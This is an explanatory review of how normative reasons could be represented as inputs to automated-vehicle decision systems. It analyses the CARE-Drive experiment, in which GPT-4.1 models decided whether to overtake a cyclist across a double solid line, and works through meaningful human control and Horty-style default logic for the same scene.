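# Structured symbolic and multimodal representations of normative reasons as inputs to AI decision systems

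## What is a normative reason, and what would it mean to give one to a machine?

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. Philosophers have mostly studied how such reasons apply to humans, but people who build automated vehicles and other decision systems have begun to ask how a machine's choices could depend on them. For example, when an automated car is stuck behind a slow cyclist, some facts of the scene favor one action and others favor another.

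*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) takes its case from a video of a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving Beta software. The car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road and follows for a long time. The opposite lane is visibly empty, but a double solid yellow line forbids crossing into it. Human drivers may well pass anyway. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 13 km/h where the limit is 50, and the car has followed 10 metres behind for 24 seconds. That exceeds both thresholds the researchers drew from earlier road studies, 10 seconds for the cyclist's discomfort and 15 for a driver's impatience. Some versions of the scene add an oncoming vehicle or a second car waiting behind.

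| Fact | What it counts for | Whose concern it is |
|---|---|---|
| A car has followed the cyclist closely for 24 seconds | Ending the close follow | The cyclist |
| The car is moving far below the speed limit | Overtaking | The passengers |
| Another car is waiting behind (some versions) | Overtaking | Its driver |
| The double solid line forbids crossing | Staying behind | Lawmakers and other road users |
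| A vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane (some versions) | Staying behind | Everyone on the road |

### Reasons, motives, rules and rewards

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a normative reason favours an action, meaning that it supports the action or helps to justify it. Most philosophers take these reasons to be facts, since only what is the case can favour an action. If the car's cameras mistake a roadside post for a cyclist, nobody is uncomfortable, so there is no reason to stop following, however high the detector's confidence score.

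Facts that nobody could have known are a harder case. In an example by Judith Thomson, someone is about to flip a light switch at home, which will, by a freak coincidence, burn the neighbour. That fact seems to count heavily against flipping the switch, yet many people cannot accept that the person ought not to flip it. Some philosophers conclude that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if it is part of that person's perspective. Others distinguish what one ought to do given all the facts from what one ought to do given the facts one knows. An oncoming car hidden by a bend raises the same question for an automated vehicle, and a designer who draws reasons from sensor data has in practice chosen to rely on the known facts.

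A motive is the consideration someone acts on, and it may or may not be a good reason. A finance minister might introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for the tax. A corrupt minister might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not. The explanation of an action can differ from both the motive and any good reason for it. Othello's motive for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, but the killing is explained by his belief that she was unfaithful, and there is no good reason for it. Language models complicate this further because they can produce a fluent justification that had no influence on the decision it accompanies. Suryana and colleagues designed their experiment with this worry in mind.

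Rules, values and rewards are also closely related to reasons. A rule, such as "do not cross a double solid line", prescribes a result for a whole class of cases. The fact that this line forbids crossing here is a reason in one scene, and other reasons can compete with it. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) prefer reasons to rules partly because a fixed rule set has to capture the full moral complexity of a setting in advance. A value, such as safety or fairness, is something worth caring about, but it does not specify which fact in the scene matters or what to do about it. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) think that writers on AI ethics overuse the word "values" and ask them to restate claims about values in more exact terms, such as "better than" or "a reason for". A reward is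 the number that a learning system receives for an action and tries to maximise over time, but a low reward for overtaking does not identify the fact that made it low.

### What a representation has to keep

Every reason has a direction, for or against, and a weight, which is how much it matters. When two reasons favour incompatible actions, the heavier one outweighs the lighter. In a well-known case that Knoks and Slavkovik use, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you could save a drowning child. You are required to save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why you owe your friend an apology.

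They use the case to separate overall categories from contributory ones. "Required", "permissible" and "right" are overall because they express the final assessment of all the relevant features. "A reason for" and "a reason against" are contributory because they count towards that assessment without settling it. The danger to the child explains why the rescue is right, but explaining why the danger is a reason takes a moral theory, and a utilitarian and a Kantian will explain it differently while agreeing about the rescue. A recording of a good driver staying behind a cyclist supplies only an overall verdict. The driver may have stayed back because of the line, a distant lorry or mere habit, and would behave differently on the next road depending on which it was.

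Weighing reasons is more complicated than the metaphor of weight suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* covers several complications, at least three of which arise in the cyclist example.

Some philosophers hold that a reason's weight can depend on which alternative an action is compared with. For example, the cyclist's discomfort at being followed closely favours overtaking over following at 10 metres, but not over dropping back to 40 metres, because dropping back would also end the close following.

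Adding the weights of reasons can also give the wrong result. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Adding can also double-count reasons that overlap. The facts that a shot would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain are both reasons not to fire, but adding their weights counts the same pain twice. A system that listed "has followed for more than 10 seconds" and "has followed for more than 20 seconds" as separate reasons would make the same mistake with the cyclist.

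Josh Gert and others argue that a reason has two weights: a justifying weight, which helps to make an action permissible, and a requiring weight, which helps to make its alternatives impermissible. Suppose that saving a child from a fire means severe burns, and that the wish to avoid the burns has 500 units of justifying weight but only 5 of requiring weight, while the child's life has 100 of each. Standing back is permissible because its justifying weight of 500 exceeds the child's requiring weight of 100, and going in is permissible because 100 exceeds 5. Both options would remain permissible if these weights changed slightly, whereas if each reason had only one weight, both would be permissible only when the weights were equal. Sergio Tenenbaum objects that reasons with two weights would let people switch between options arbitrarily. If Gert is right, a passenger's wish to get home sooner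 could make a lawful overtake permissible without ever making it compulsory.

Some facts cancel a reason rather than outweigh it. A promise made under coercion may be no reason at all, and philosophers call the coercion a disabler. If a police officer waves the car across the double line, the line stops counting against crossing, even without a weightier reason to cross. Other facts strengthen or weaken a reason without cancelling it. Someone's need for help gives you more reason to act when you are the only person nearby, and arguably less when the trouble is their own fault.

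Joseph Raz described a further kind of reason, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose you promise your partner to spend a bonus only with your daughter's good in mind. The enjoyment you would get from an espresso machine is still a reason to buy one, but the promise rules out buying it for that reason. Similarly, if a double line on the road is only a weighty reason against crossing, a long enough delay will outweigh it. If the line excludes the passengers' convenience from consideration, no delay will justify crossing, though an obstruction or an emergency still might. Critics dislike the implication that one should sometimes act against the balance of reasons, and Daniel Whiting doubts that anyone can, for a reason, refrain from acting on another reason. Whiting's doubt concerns human psychology and has less force for a machine, since an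 engineer can leave the delay out of the calculation.

The hardest property of reasons to write down is their dependence on context. Jonathan Dancy argued that a fact can be a reason for an action in one setting and a reason against it in another. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but not if the activity is humiliating people. A car waiting behind you is normally a slight reason to overtake, but it becomes a reason not to once it has begun to pull out. Opponents can reply that the real reason was some more exact fact, and Garrett Cullity and Ralf Bader deny that the humiliation case shows a genuine reversal. If they are right, a designer can handle such cases by describing facts more finely. Dancy instead concludes that context matters in too many ways for any finite set of principles to capture, a view called particularism. If he is right, no finite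 specification could capture them either. Several philosophers accept that context changes reasons without accepting particularism.

### Where a reason can enter the system

A system's policy is the function that determines how it acts from what it observes. Jahn and colleagues describe the process in two steps. At each moment *t*, the system combines its previous internal state with a new observation, b<sub>t</sub> = u(b<sub>t−1</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>), and the policy then returns an action, a<sub>t</sub> = π(b<sub>t</sub>). In a learned driving system, π is usually a neural network, and training sets its numerical parameters. Conditioning a policy means giving it a further input c, such as a destination or a set of priorities, so that a<sub>t</sub> = π(b<sub>t</sub>, c). The same scene can then lead to different actions depending on c.

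Two kinds of large network come up repeatedly in this field. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, such as a recommendation to overtake with a few sentences of justification. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same inputs but produces actions, such as the path a car should drive.

Designers can supply reasons as an input at the time of decision, so that the policy becomes π(b, r), where r holds the reasons. Suryana and colleagues did this with text, comparing a VLM's decisions with and without a statement of human reasons in its instructions. Supplying r does not guarantee that it will affect the decision, because a network can learn to ignore an input or never learn to use it.

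Reasons can instead limit which actions a system may take. In GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose, a Moral Module works out from explicit reasons which types of action are permissible, a Decision-Making Module chooses the most effective action of those types, and a Guard blocks anything else. This design ensures that the reasons affect what the system does, provided the Guard works. But a limit alone only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden. If it permits following the cyclist at both 10 metres and 40, the cyclist's discomfort can't affect the choice between those distances through the limit.

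The remaining place to supply reasons is the training material. Developers can attach written explanations to recorded drives, or build considerations into the reward, and the finished policy then runs on b alone. Anything the reasons contributed is somewhere in the network's parameters. Suryana and colleagues object to one version, in which people watch driving videos and then write explanations for them. These explanations describe behaviour the annotators have already observed, so training on them gives no direct evidence that the model's stated reasoning influences its actions.

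These approaches differ in practice when the law changes. Suppose a country lets cars cross a double line to pass a cyclist. If reasons are an input, the operator edits r. If they are a limit, the system recomputes the permitted set and the policy stays as it was. If they appear only in the training material, the developer has to retrain the model and cannot point to a particular parameter as the old prohibition. Jahn and colleagues call this last difficulty the flattening problem, in which a single opaque policy merges the pursuit of a goal with the norms that should restrain it, so nobody can inspect or contest the norms separately.

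### The tracking condition

A philosophical account of control gives designers another motive to care about the form of a reason. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it referred to the principle that people should remain in control of, and responsible for, decisions to use force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The tracing condition requires that a system's conduct be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.

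The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, where a belief tracks the truth if it would have been different had the truth been different. A correct output is therefore not enough to show tracking. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by looking for snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, a car that stays behind a cyclist on a road with a double line may not be responding to the line. To find out, one has to ask what the car would do if the line were broken and everything else stayed the same.

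Their definition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose reasons count. Choosing the relevant ones is itself a moral decision, and a system can meet the condition while serving bad ends. To make this choice more orderly, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arranged reasons by how closely they bear on a vehicle's behaviour, from the intention to steer or brake, through plans such as getting home, to a society's norms and values. They argue that in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car responded to the driver's wish to hand over the controls but could not respond to his more general wish to arrive safely. Designers therefore need a framework that represents how reasons relate to one another and to the system's behaviour.

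Normative reasons differ from intentions and plans, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that a system should track the reasons. A driver may intend to overtake, believing the opposite lane is clear when a van is coming. A car that tracks the driver's intention will pull out, while one that tracks the normative reasons will not. This is a strong argument for recording the facts themselves, which sensors or people can check, as well as what people want.

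The "what if it were otherwise" test also requires something definite to vary. A structured reason has separate fields for the fact, the action it bears on, its direction, its weight, whose reason it is and where in the scene it holds. An experimenter can then shorten the time spent following from 24 seconds to 5, without changing the line or the traffic, and see whether the decision changes. A plain list of such records would still omit how reasons affect one another, which philosophers have also described. The officer's signal affects the line's force as a reason, and an exclusionary rule excludes the passengers' hurry as a reason, so the format must also record when one entry cancels, excludes or changes the weight of another.

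## What happens when a driving model is given reasons as text?

The most direct way to give a model reasons when it makes a decision is to include them in its prompt, the text it receives along with the scene. Suryana and colleagues submitted an experiment that did this to *Transportation Research Part C* in February 2026. They asked vision-language models whether the car stuck behind the cyclist should overtake, with and without a statement of human reasons. With one model, adding the statement changed the answer from never overtaking to always overtaking. The experiment also varied the traffic and the length of the model's explanation, and those results were stranger.

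### What went into the prompt

Each query combined a scene with an instruction. The scene consisted of one or two still images of the driver's view in the CARLA driving simulator and a list of facts in words and numbers. The list gave the speeds, the distance to the cyclist, the widths of the lane (3 metres) and the car (1.8 metres), and any other traffic. The images showed only the view ahead, so information about a car behind could come only from the list.

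The researchers place the car in the middle of its lane and the cyclist 2.5 metres from the "lane centerline", an ambiguous phrase. If it means the middle of the lane, the cyclist is riding a metre outside the lane, and the car could pass with over a metre to spare without touching the double line. They probably meant the line that divides the two directions of traffic, but a model that took the description literally would face a much easier problem.

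The instruction began with a fixed statement that the model was the decision-making component of an automated vehicle. The researchers then varied the reasons R, the thought strategy T and the explanation length L. They either asked for a decision directly, asked the model to reason step by step ("chain-of-thought"), or asked it to work through the benefits and risks of each option before choosing ("tree-of-thought"). The explanation could be a few sentences or as long as the model liked. In their notation,

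D, E = f(S, I(R, T, L)),

where f is the model, D its decision and E its explanation. Comparing D when R is empty with D when R is filled in, for the same S, T and L, measures what the reasons contribute.

The model could choose only between overtaking and staying behind, so dropping back to give the cyclist more room was not an option.

R covered 13 categories. Five concern the drive (safety, comfort, efficiency, obeying the rules and environmental impact), five are social (fairness, acceptance, interaction, appropriate social behaviour and adaptation to the local culture), and three concern control of the vehicle (transitions of control, continuous control, and vigilance and readiness). The categories come from interviews with automated-vehicle experts reported in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues,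 2026). The prompt always included all 13, arranged as a policy in which avoiding physical harm came first and the other considerations, including legality, were traded off under explicit principles.

R specified which kinds of fact matter and how to settle conflicts between them, but it included no facts about this particular scene, so it contained no normative reasons in the strict sense. The 24 seconds of close following were in O, which the model received with or without R. The experiment was therefore closer to a test of instructions about weighing reasons than of the reasons themselves.

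### Overtaking with and without the reasons

The first stage used the simplest scene, with no oncoming vehicle and nobody behind. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, running each combination of model and prompt 30 times. The table shows in how many of those runs the model chose to overtake.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
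| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons and chain-of-thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reasons and tree-of-thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Suryana and colleagues also report that no model overtook when they asked for step-by-step reasoning without supplying R, so such reasoning alone cannot explain the change. However, R had no effect on GPT-4.1 nano until the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

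They read the higher counts as better agreement with human experts, because a clear majority of those they had interviewed recommended overtaking despite the prohibition. They also checked whether the model's explanations covered the illegality, and in a later set of 360 answers from GPT-4.1, every explanation described crossing the double line as against the law. So the model had not simply missed the line, although an accurate mention of the prohibition doesn't show how much it affected the decision.

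### Changing the traffic and the length of the explanation

The researchers then kept the model (GPT-4.1) and the reasons the same and tested three traffic scenes with both explanation lengths. In the second scene, an oncoming vehicle would be 8.5 seconds from collision while the car was in the opposite lane. They considered this cautious because a study of real drivers overtaking cyclists found an average margin of about 3.3 seconds. In the third scene, the road ahead was empty but another car was waiting behind.

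| Scene | Strategy | Overtook, free-length explanation | Overtook, short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other traffic | Chain-of-thought | 50% | 97% |
| No other traffic | Tree-of-thought | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle | Chain-of-thought | 30% | 0% |
| Oncoming vehicle | Tree-of-thought | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind | Chain-of-thought | 17% | 10% |
| Car behind | Tree-of-thought | 40% | 3% |

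With tree-of-thought prompting and free-length explanations, GPT-4.1 overtook more often when a vehicle was coming towards it (93%) than when the road was empty (77%). No consideration in R seems to justify this. With short explanations, the oncoming vehicle reduced overtaking from 97% to zero, as expected.

Asking for a shorter explanation also made overtaking more common on an empty road but eliminated it when a vehicle was approaching. Perhaps the model follows the most conspicuous feature of the scene when it answers briefly and finds considerations on both sides when it answers at length, but that doesn't explain why a car behind cut overtaking from 97% to 3% in the short tree-of-thought condition, although the road ahead was still clear. Those two scenes used the same image, so the whole difference came from the list of facts.

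Explanation length matters in practice because longer answers take more time. Short answers took 4 to 6 seconds on average, while free-length answers took 17 to 20. With tree-of-thought prompting and an oncoming vehicle, GPT-4.1 took 19.6 seconds to respond, more than twice the length of the gap it was deciding about.

The researchers therefore used short explanations when they connected the model to a moving car in the CARLA simulator. The car matched the cyclist's speed while it queried the model twice. A third query would have broken a tie, but the two answers always agreed. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind the cyclist when a vehicle was approaching. Suryana and colleagues say this matches their earlier findings. It does match those for short explanations, but with free-length explanations and an oncoming vehicle, the same prompt had favoured overtaking 93% of the time.

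### The regression

In the second stage, the researchers fixed the model and the tree-of-thought strategy, used the images with the oncoming vehicle throughout, and varied five things:

- the time to collision with the oncoming vehicle, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds in five steps
- whether a car was waiting behind
- whether the passenger was in a hurry
- how long the car had followed the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds)
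- whether the explanation was short or free-length

That makes 120 combinations and, at 30 runs each, 3,600 decisions. They summarised the decisions with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of overtaking, meaning the probability of overtaking divided by the probability of staying behind. Their fitted equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015 TTC + 1.330 B − 0.872 U − 0.049 F − 4.184 L,

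where p is the probability of overtaking. TTC is the time to collision and F the following time, each rescaled so that the smallest value tested is 0 and the largest is 1. B is 1 if there is a car behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the explanation must be short. When all five are zero, the equation gives a 12.4% chance of overtaking. The last column below shows the chance after changing one factor from 0 to 1.

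| Factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap to oncoming vehicle | 3.015 | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 1.330 | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | −0.872 | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Longest following time | −0.049 | 0.95 | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | −4.184 | 0.015 | 0.2% |

Every effect except that of following time was statistically significant.

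For the largest gap with a car behind, no hurry, the shortest following time and a free-length explanation, the right-hand side is −1.953 + 3.015 + 1.330 = 2.392. The odds of overtaking are e<sup>2.392</sup>, or about 10.9 to 1, and the probability is 10.9 / 11.9, or about 92%. Requiring a short explanation in the same road situation subtracts 4.184, which leaves −1.792. The odds fall to 0.17 to 1 and the probability to about 14%.

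Explanation length thus has the largest coefficient in the equation, larger than the one for the gap to an oncoming vehicle. It is also the only one of the five factors that gives no reason for or against overtaking, so a system that responded only to reasons would have a coefficient near zero for it.

The equation is only a rough guide because it assumes that each factor shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the others, which is not true of the data. Suryana and colleagues report that overtaking was close to zero in all the short-explanation conditions, so the 14% is probably too high. For the largest gap, nobody behind, no hurry and 24 seconds of following, the equation gives about 73% with a free-length explanation, but the same conditions produced 93% in the first stage. The equation was also fitted only to scenes with an oncoming vehicle, so it cannot show that short explanations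 encouraged overtaking on an empty road.

### Hurry, delay and the car behind

GPT-4.1 overtook less when the passenger was in a hurry, although a hurry should count in favour of overtaking, if it counts at all. The effect would be small but positive if the model gave the hurry little weight, and zero if it treated the double line as excluding the passenger's convenience. The researchers had expected more overtaking and suggest that the model may put safety ahead of efficiency, but that would explain indifference to the hurry better than a negative effect. Mentioning a hurry might also prompt the model to warn against rushing, but the experiment cannot test this.

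Suryana and colleagues found no effect of following time, which they used to represent delay and impatience, and they take this as a sign that the model doesn't respond to those reasons. But following time also represents the cyclist's discomfort, which by their threshold begins after 10 seconds. The shortest time they tested was 12 seconds, so discomfort was present in every condition, and nobody can tell from these data what the model would do without it. Elsewhere, however, they cite the same field test for discomfort at around 20 seconds, in which case only the 24-second condition would exceed the threshold.

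An average near zero may also hide effects that cancel out. When explanations were short, overtaking rose somewhat the longer the car had been following. When explanations could be any length and the car had followed for 18 or 24 seconds, overtaking sometimes declined at the largest gaps.

The effect of the car behind is the most awkward result for the claim that the model was responding to reasons. A car behind made overtaking more likely in the regression, where a vehicle was always approaching, but much less likely in the first stage, where the road ahead was empty. Suryana and colleagues attribute the increase to social pressure and don't try to reconcile it with the earlier decrease. Either effect can be explained, because a car behind can be a reason to overtake or, once it pulls out, a reason not to. But unless someone specifies in advance which contexts should reverse a reason, any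 significant coefficient, positive or negative, can pass as sensitivity to reasons.

### How much of this was a response to reasons?

Suryana and colleagues are inconsistent about what they have established. Their abstract presents the method as a way to assess whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but their discussion claims only systematic associations, not a causal relationship. This disclaimer seems too modest for the first stage. They chose when to include R and kept everything else the same, so the jump from 0 to 30 was an effect of the text. It is still unclear which part of the text caused the jump, and whether the model used the considerations as reasons.

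R may simply have given the model permission to break the law. Without R, GPT-4.1 treated the double line as decisive. R put physical harm first and then listed legality among several things to balance, which implies that legality can be outweighed. A single sentence saying this might have produced the same result without any mention of comfort, fairness or efficiency. The researchers describe R as outcome-neutral because it includes the considerations behind the experts' recommendations but not the recommendations themselves. But most of those experts favoured overtaking, and principles drawn from their answers may favour it too. Because the 13 categories always appeared together, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

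The choice of configuration is another problem. The researchers picked the model and thought strategy that most often gave the experts' answer, which was always to overtake, so a model that overtook indiscriminately would have scored perfectly. This doesn't undermine the basic effect, since eight of the nine combinations of model and strategy overtook at least sometimes once R was present. But the chosen configuration's close agreement with the experts is partly a result of how it was selected.

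The experts also did not answer the question used to choose between the two thought strategies. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) reprints the interview questions. The experts read about a passenger who had to reach an important meeting on time, with the opposite lane empty. They ranked staying behind, passing within the lane, and passing by using the opposite lane. Yet the CARE-Drive team counted overtaking in front of an oncoming vehicle as agreement with these experts, and preferred tree-of-thought partly because it overtook in that situation 93% of the time, against 30% for chain-of-thought. The scenario the experts judged also included the passenger's hurry, but adding the hurry to the model's prompt made the model less likely to do what most of them recommended.

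The researchers also say tree-of-thought is more stable than chain-of-thought across explanation lengths, but their results support this only for the empty road. Shortening the explanation changed tree-of-thought's results by 93 percentage points with an oncoming vehicle and 37 with a car behind, compared with 30 and 7 for chain-of-thought.

They also contradict themselves about the calibration. In the methods section, they say the first step, which produced the 30 out of 30, used free-length explanations, but in the results section they say it used short ones. Short explanations fit that score better, because repeating the empty-road scene gave 97% with short explanations and only 50% or 77% with free-length ones. If the methods section is right, chain-of-thought fell from 30 out of 30 to 15 out of 30 on what should have been the same prompt, which chance could hardly explain.

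The second stage has a more basic gap. Suryana and colleagues describe it as comparing decisions with and without reasons as the context changes, but every run they report included R. The results therefore show how GPT-4.1 responds to traffic when it has the policy, but not whether the policy made it responsive. Testing that would require running the same conditions without R. If GPT-4.1 never overtook in front of an oncoming vehicle in those runs, as it never did without R on the empty road, then the policy at least made variation possible.

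That stage also varied only the text. The stated time to collision went from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds while the images stayed the same, so the results show that the model is sensitive to a written number. They don't show whether it would respond to the same change if it had to judge the gap from the images, which matters more for a car.

The researchers acknowledge that the small number of runs adds some uncertainty. A rate of 50% from 30 runs is compatible with a true rate between about a third and two-thirds. More runs would narrow that range, but they would still test only one model with one wording of the prompt.

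The models were already dated when the study appeared. Suryana and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 was available but that access and cost kept them from using it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *prompt guidance* describes as more concise by default than earlier models. Explanation length strongly affected GPT-4.1, so the percentages may not carry over to the newer model, even if the same prompt still changes the decision.

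### From text to structured inputs

The CARE-Drive article was still under review in June 2026, when Suryana listed it under a slightly different title ("method" instead of "framework"). No one appears to have independently replicated the work. Suryana plans to continue working on the reasoning of vision-language models at the Bandung Institute of Technology, with the Intelligent Vehicles Group in Delft. The dissertation also suggests a different design, in which a large model proposes explanations for a vehicle's actions and a separate component with explicit human reasons built in evaluates them.

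In discussing their article's limitations, Suryana and colleagues recognise that the responses they measured may depend on how the prompt expresses the reasons. They suggest trying "structured symbolic inputs or multimodal reasoning representations" to test whether the results hold. They also propose combining their test with training methods or architectures designed to link decisions to structured reasons. They don't specify a format for either kind of input. A symbolic version would at least have to separate the reasons that R combined, so that an experimenter could remove the cyclist's comfort, or change the rank of legality, without changing the other entries. A multimodal version would have to connect an entry such as the gap to the oncoming vehicle with the vehicle in the image. In the second stage, the vehicle in the image stayed the same whatever number the prompt gave.

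## How can reasons be written in logic?

Logic can separate the reasons that the CARE-Drive prompt combined. Each reason has its own rule, a priority order settles conflicts between rules, and anyone can calculate the verdict and check which rules produced it. The philosopher John Horty developed the version that Jahn and colleagues use in GRACE.

### Facts, default rules and priorities

A default rule links a fact to a conclusion or action that the fact favours, and the rule holds unless another rule defeats it. The textbook example is "birds fly". If Tweety is a bird, the rule supports the conclusion that Tweety flies. If Tweety is also a penguin, a stronger rule about penguins supports the opposite conclusion. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty proposes that default rules also explain how reasons support actions.

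A theory of this kind has three parts, written ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the background facts, D contains the default rules, and < orders the rules by priority, where δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ has priority over rule δ. The order can be partial, so some pairs of rules may be unranked.

The task is to find the right subset of D to act on. Any subset is called a scenario, S, and four definitions test it. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, restate them for software agents:

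- Triggered(S): the rules whose premises follow from W together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- Conflicted(S): the rules whose conclusions contradict W together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- Defeated(S): the rules that face a triggered rule of higher priority whose conclusion, given W, contradicts their own.
- Binding(S): the triggered rules that are neither conflicted nor defeated.

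A scenario is proper if S = Binding(S). In other words, someone who adopted exactly these rules would find that exactly these rules bind.

Whether two reasons conflict depends on the scene, because W can record which actions exclude each other. Baum and colleagues use the example of a delivery robot near a narrow bridge. A person in the water is a reason to rescue them, and a person on the bridge is a reason to wait, since the robot would otherwise push them off. If the robot can do both, both rules bind. If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the one in the water, W also contains ¬(wait ∧ rescue), and only the higher-ranked rescue rule binds.

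The test S = Binding(S) can accept a scenario that supports itself. If a car's decision to overtake counted as a reason to overtake, a scenario containing that rule would pass without any fact behind it. Horty therefore also requires a proper scenario to be grounded in W. Other theories have no proper scenario at all, such as one in which overtaking triggers a stronger reason not to overtake. Baum and colleagues avoid both problems because their premises are always facts about the scene and their conclusions are always actions, so no conclusion can trigger a rule.

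### The cyclist case worked through

Three rules are enough to express the reasons in the case of the car behind the cyclist. The priorities among the rules follow the views of the experts interviewed before the CARE-Drive experiment, most of whom would cross the line to overtake if the road were empty.

| Rule | Fact | Action it favours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line rule | A solid line forbids crossing | Staying behind | Lowest |
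| Discomfort rule | The car has followed closely for a long time | Overtaking | Middle |
| Oncoming rule | A vehicle is approaching and near | Staying behind | Highest |

On the empty road, W contains the solid line, the long period of close following and ¬(stay ∧ overtake). Nothing supports the premise of the oncoming rule, so only four scenarios need checking.

| Scenario | Rules that bind in it | Proper? |
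|---|---|---|
| No rules | Discomfort rule | No |
| Line rule | None | No |
| Discomfort rule | Discomfort rule | Yes |
| Line rule and discomfort rule | None | No |

In the second row, the line rule fails because the discomfort rule has a true premise, a higher priority and a contrary conclusion. The discomfort rule also fails, because the scenario already includes the conclusion that the car should stay behind. In the last row, the two conclusions contradict each other. The only proper scenario contains the discomfort rule, so the car should overtake.

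If the oncoming vehicle is added to W, all three rules have true premises. The oncoming rule defeats the discomfort rule, and nothing outranks the oncoming rule, so the scenario containing only that rule is proper and the car should stay behind.

### How the law drops out of the grounds

The verdict is right, but it rests on the oncoming vehicle alone. The line also favours staying behind, but the line rule does not bind because the discomfort rule defeats it. By definition, a stronger rule must be triggered to defeat an opposing rule, but it need not prevail. The discomfort rule has a true premise and outranks the line rule, so it defeats the line rule even though the oncoming rule defeats the discomfort rule. The scenario containing both the line rule and the oncoming rule isn't proper, because only the oncoming rule binds in it.

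If the car reported only its binding rules, it would therefore omit the law, and an inspector might conclude that the car had ignored the line. In Horty's theory, the premise of any triggered rule is a reason, and binding rules supply the good reasons. A log of all the triggered rules would still include the line.

The omission can also affect what the car does. Suppose the line is a reason to keep all four wheels on the car's own side, and the oncoming vehicle is a reason only to keep out of its path. The car may have room to wait half a metre over the line without obstructing anyone. The theory permits this because only the oncoming rule binds, even though the sole reason for crossing the line was to overtake, which the car can no longer do.

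In logics that model reasoning as competing arguments, reinstatement means that a defeated argument recovers when the argument that defeated it is itself defeated. Most of these logics allow reinstatement. Horty argued against it in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001), and Prakken describes the dispute in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*.

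One of Horty's examples has three rules: Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X tend to have at least half a million. Each rule outranks the one before it. For a new employee in department X, the last rule defeats the middle one. If defeating the middle rule reinstated the first, we would conclude that the new employee is a millionaire, which is clearly unwarranted.

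Prakken agrees about the employee but blames the way the rules are written. Being new makes someone an exception to the generalisation about employees, and a new employee who works in department X is still new. Prakken would write this as an explicit exception clause that switches off the first rule, and keep reinstatement for other cases.

One such case concerns sentencing. A prison term of up to six years is acceptable for theft. If the thief was poor, a term of more than three years is unacceptable. If the theft happened during a riot, only a term of more than four years is acceptable. Again, each rule outranks the one before. Prakken thinks a poor person who stole during a riot should get between four and six years. The six-year limit comes from the first rule, so without reinstatement the sentence would have no upper limit. Prakken suggests that reasons about punishment can outweigh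 each other without blocking each other.

The cyclist case is closer to the theft than to Microsoft. Following the cyclist closely for a long time may outweigh the prohibition on crossing the line, but it doesn't make the road an exception to that prohibition. So once the oncoming vehicle rules out overtaking, the prohibition should count again. Horty's objection is stronger when priority comes from specificity, as with penguins and birds, because the specific information replaces the general.

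Changing the order of calculation can also restore the line rule. Gerhard Brewka's prioritised default logic applies the strongest applicable rule first and works down, skipping any rule that contradicts the conclusions so far. In the example with the wheels, it would apply the oncoming rule, skip the discomfort rule and then apply the line rule, so the car would wait on its own side.

### Reasoning about priorities

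So far the designer has fixed the order of priority in advance, but people also argue about which reasons should take priority. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) lists several possible grounds for priority, including specificity, the reliability of a source, and authority, as when a colonel's order overrides a major's.

Horty handles such arguments by allowing priorities to be derived from rules. The theory becomes ⟨W, D⟩, without a separate order. Statements such as "δ<sub>1</sub> < δ<sub>2</sub>" can appear in W or as the conclusions of default rules. W also includes the axioms that make these statements behave as an order, such as "if δ<sub>1</sub> < δ<sub>2</sub>, then not δ<sub>2</sub> < δ<sub>1</sub>". Each scenario then implies its own priorities, and it is proper if it passes the earlier test using those priorities.

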